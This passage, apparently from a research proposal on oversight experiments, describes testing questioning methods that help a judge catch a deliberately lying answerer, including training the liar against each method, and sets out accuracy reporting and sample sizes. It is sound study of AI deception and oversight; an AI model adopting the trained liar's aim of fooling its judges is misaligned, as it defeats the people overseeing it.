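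Experiments should test each questioning method against a truthful answerer, a careless one and a liar. The liar should be trained against each method separately. Otherwise a new method might win only because the liar hasn't trained against it. The tasks should include some in which the judge can't see a document, as in the story experiments, and some in which it sees everything but lacks the skill to understand it.

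The researchers should report accuracy separately for true and false claims, because a method that makes the judge suspicious of everything would catch more lies but also reject more honest answers. They would also need far more cases than most earlier studies had. Detecting a rise in judge accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent would take about 1,090 independent claims per condition, by the usual standards of an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. That is impractical with human judges reading long stories but easy with models, so it would be sensible to compare all six conditions with models first and then test the best two or three with people.
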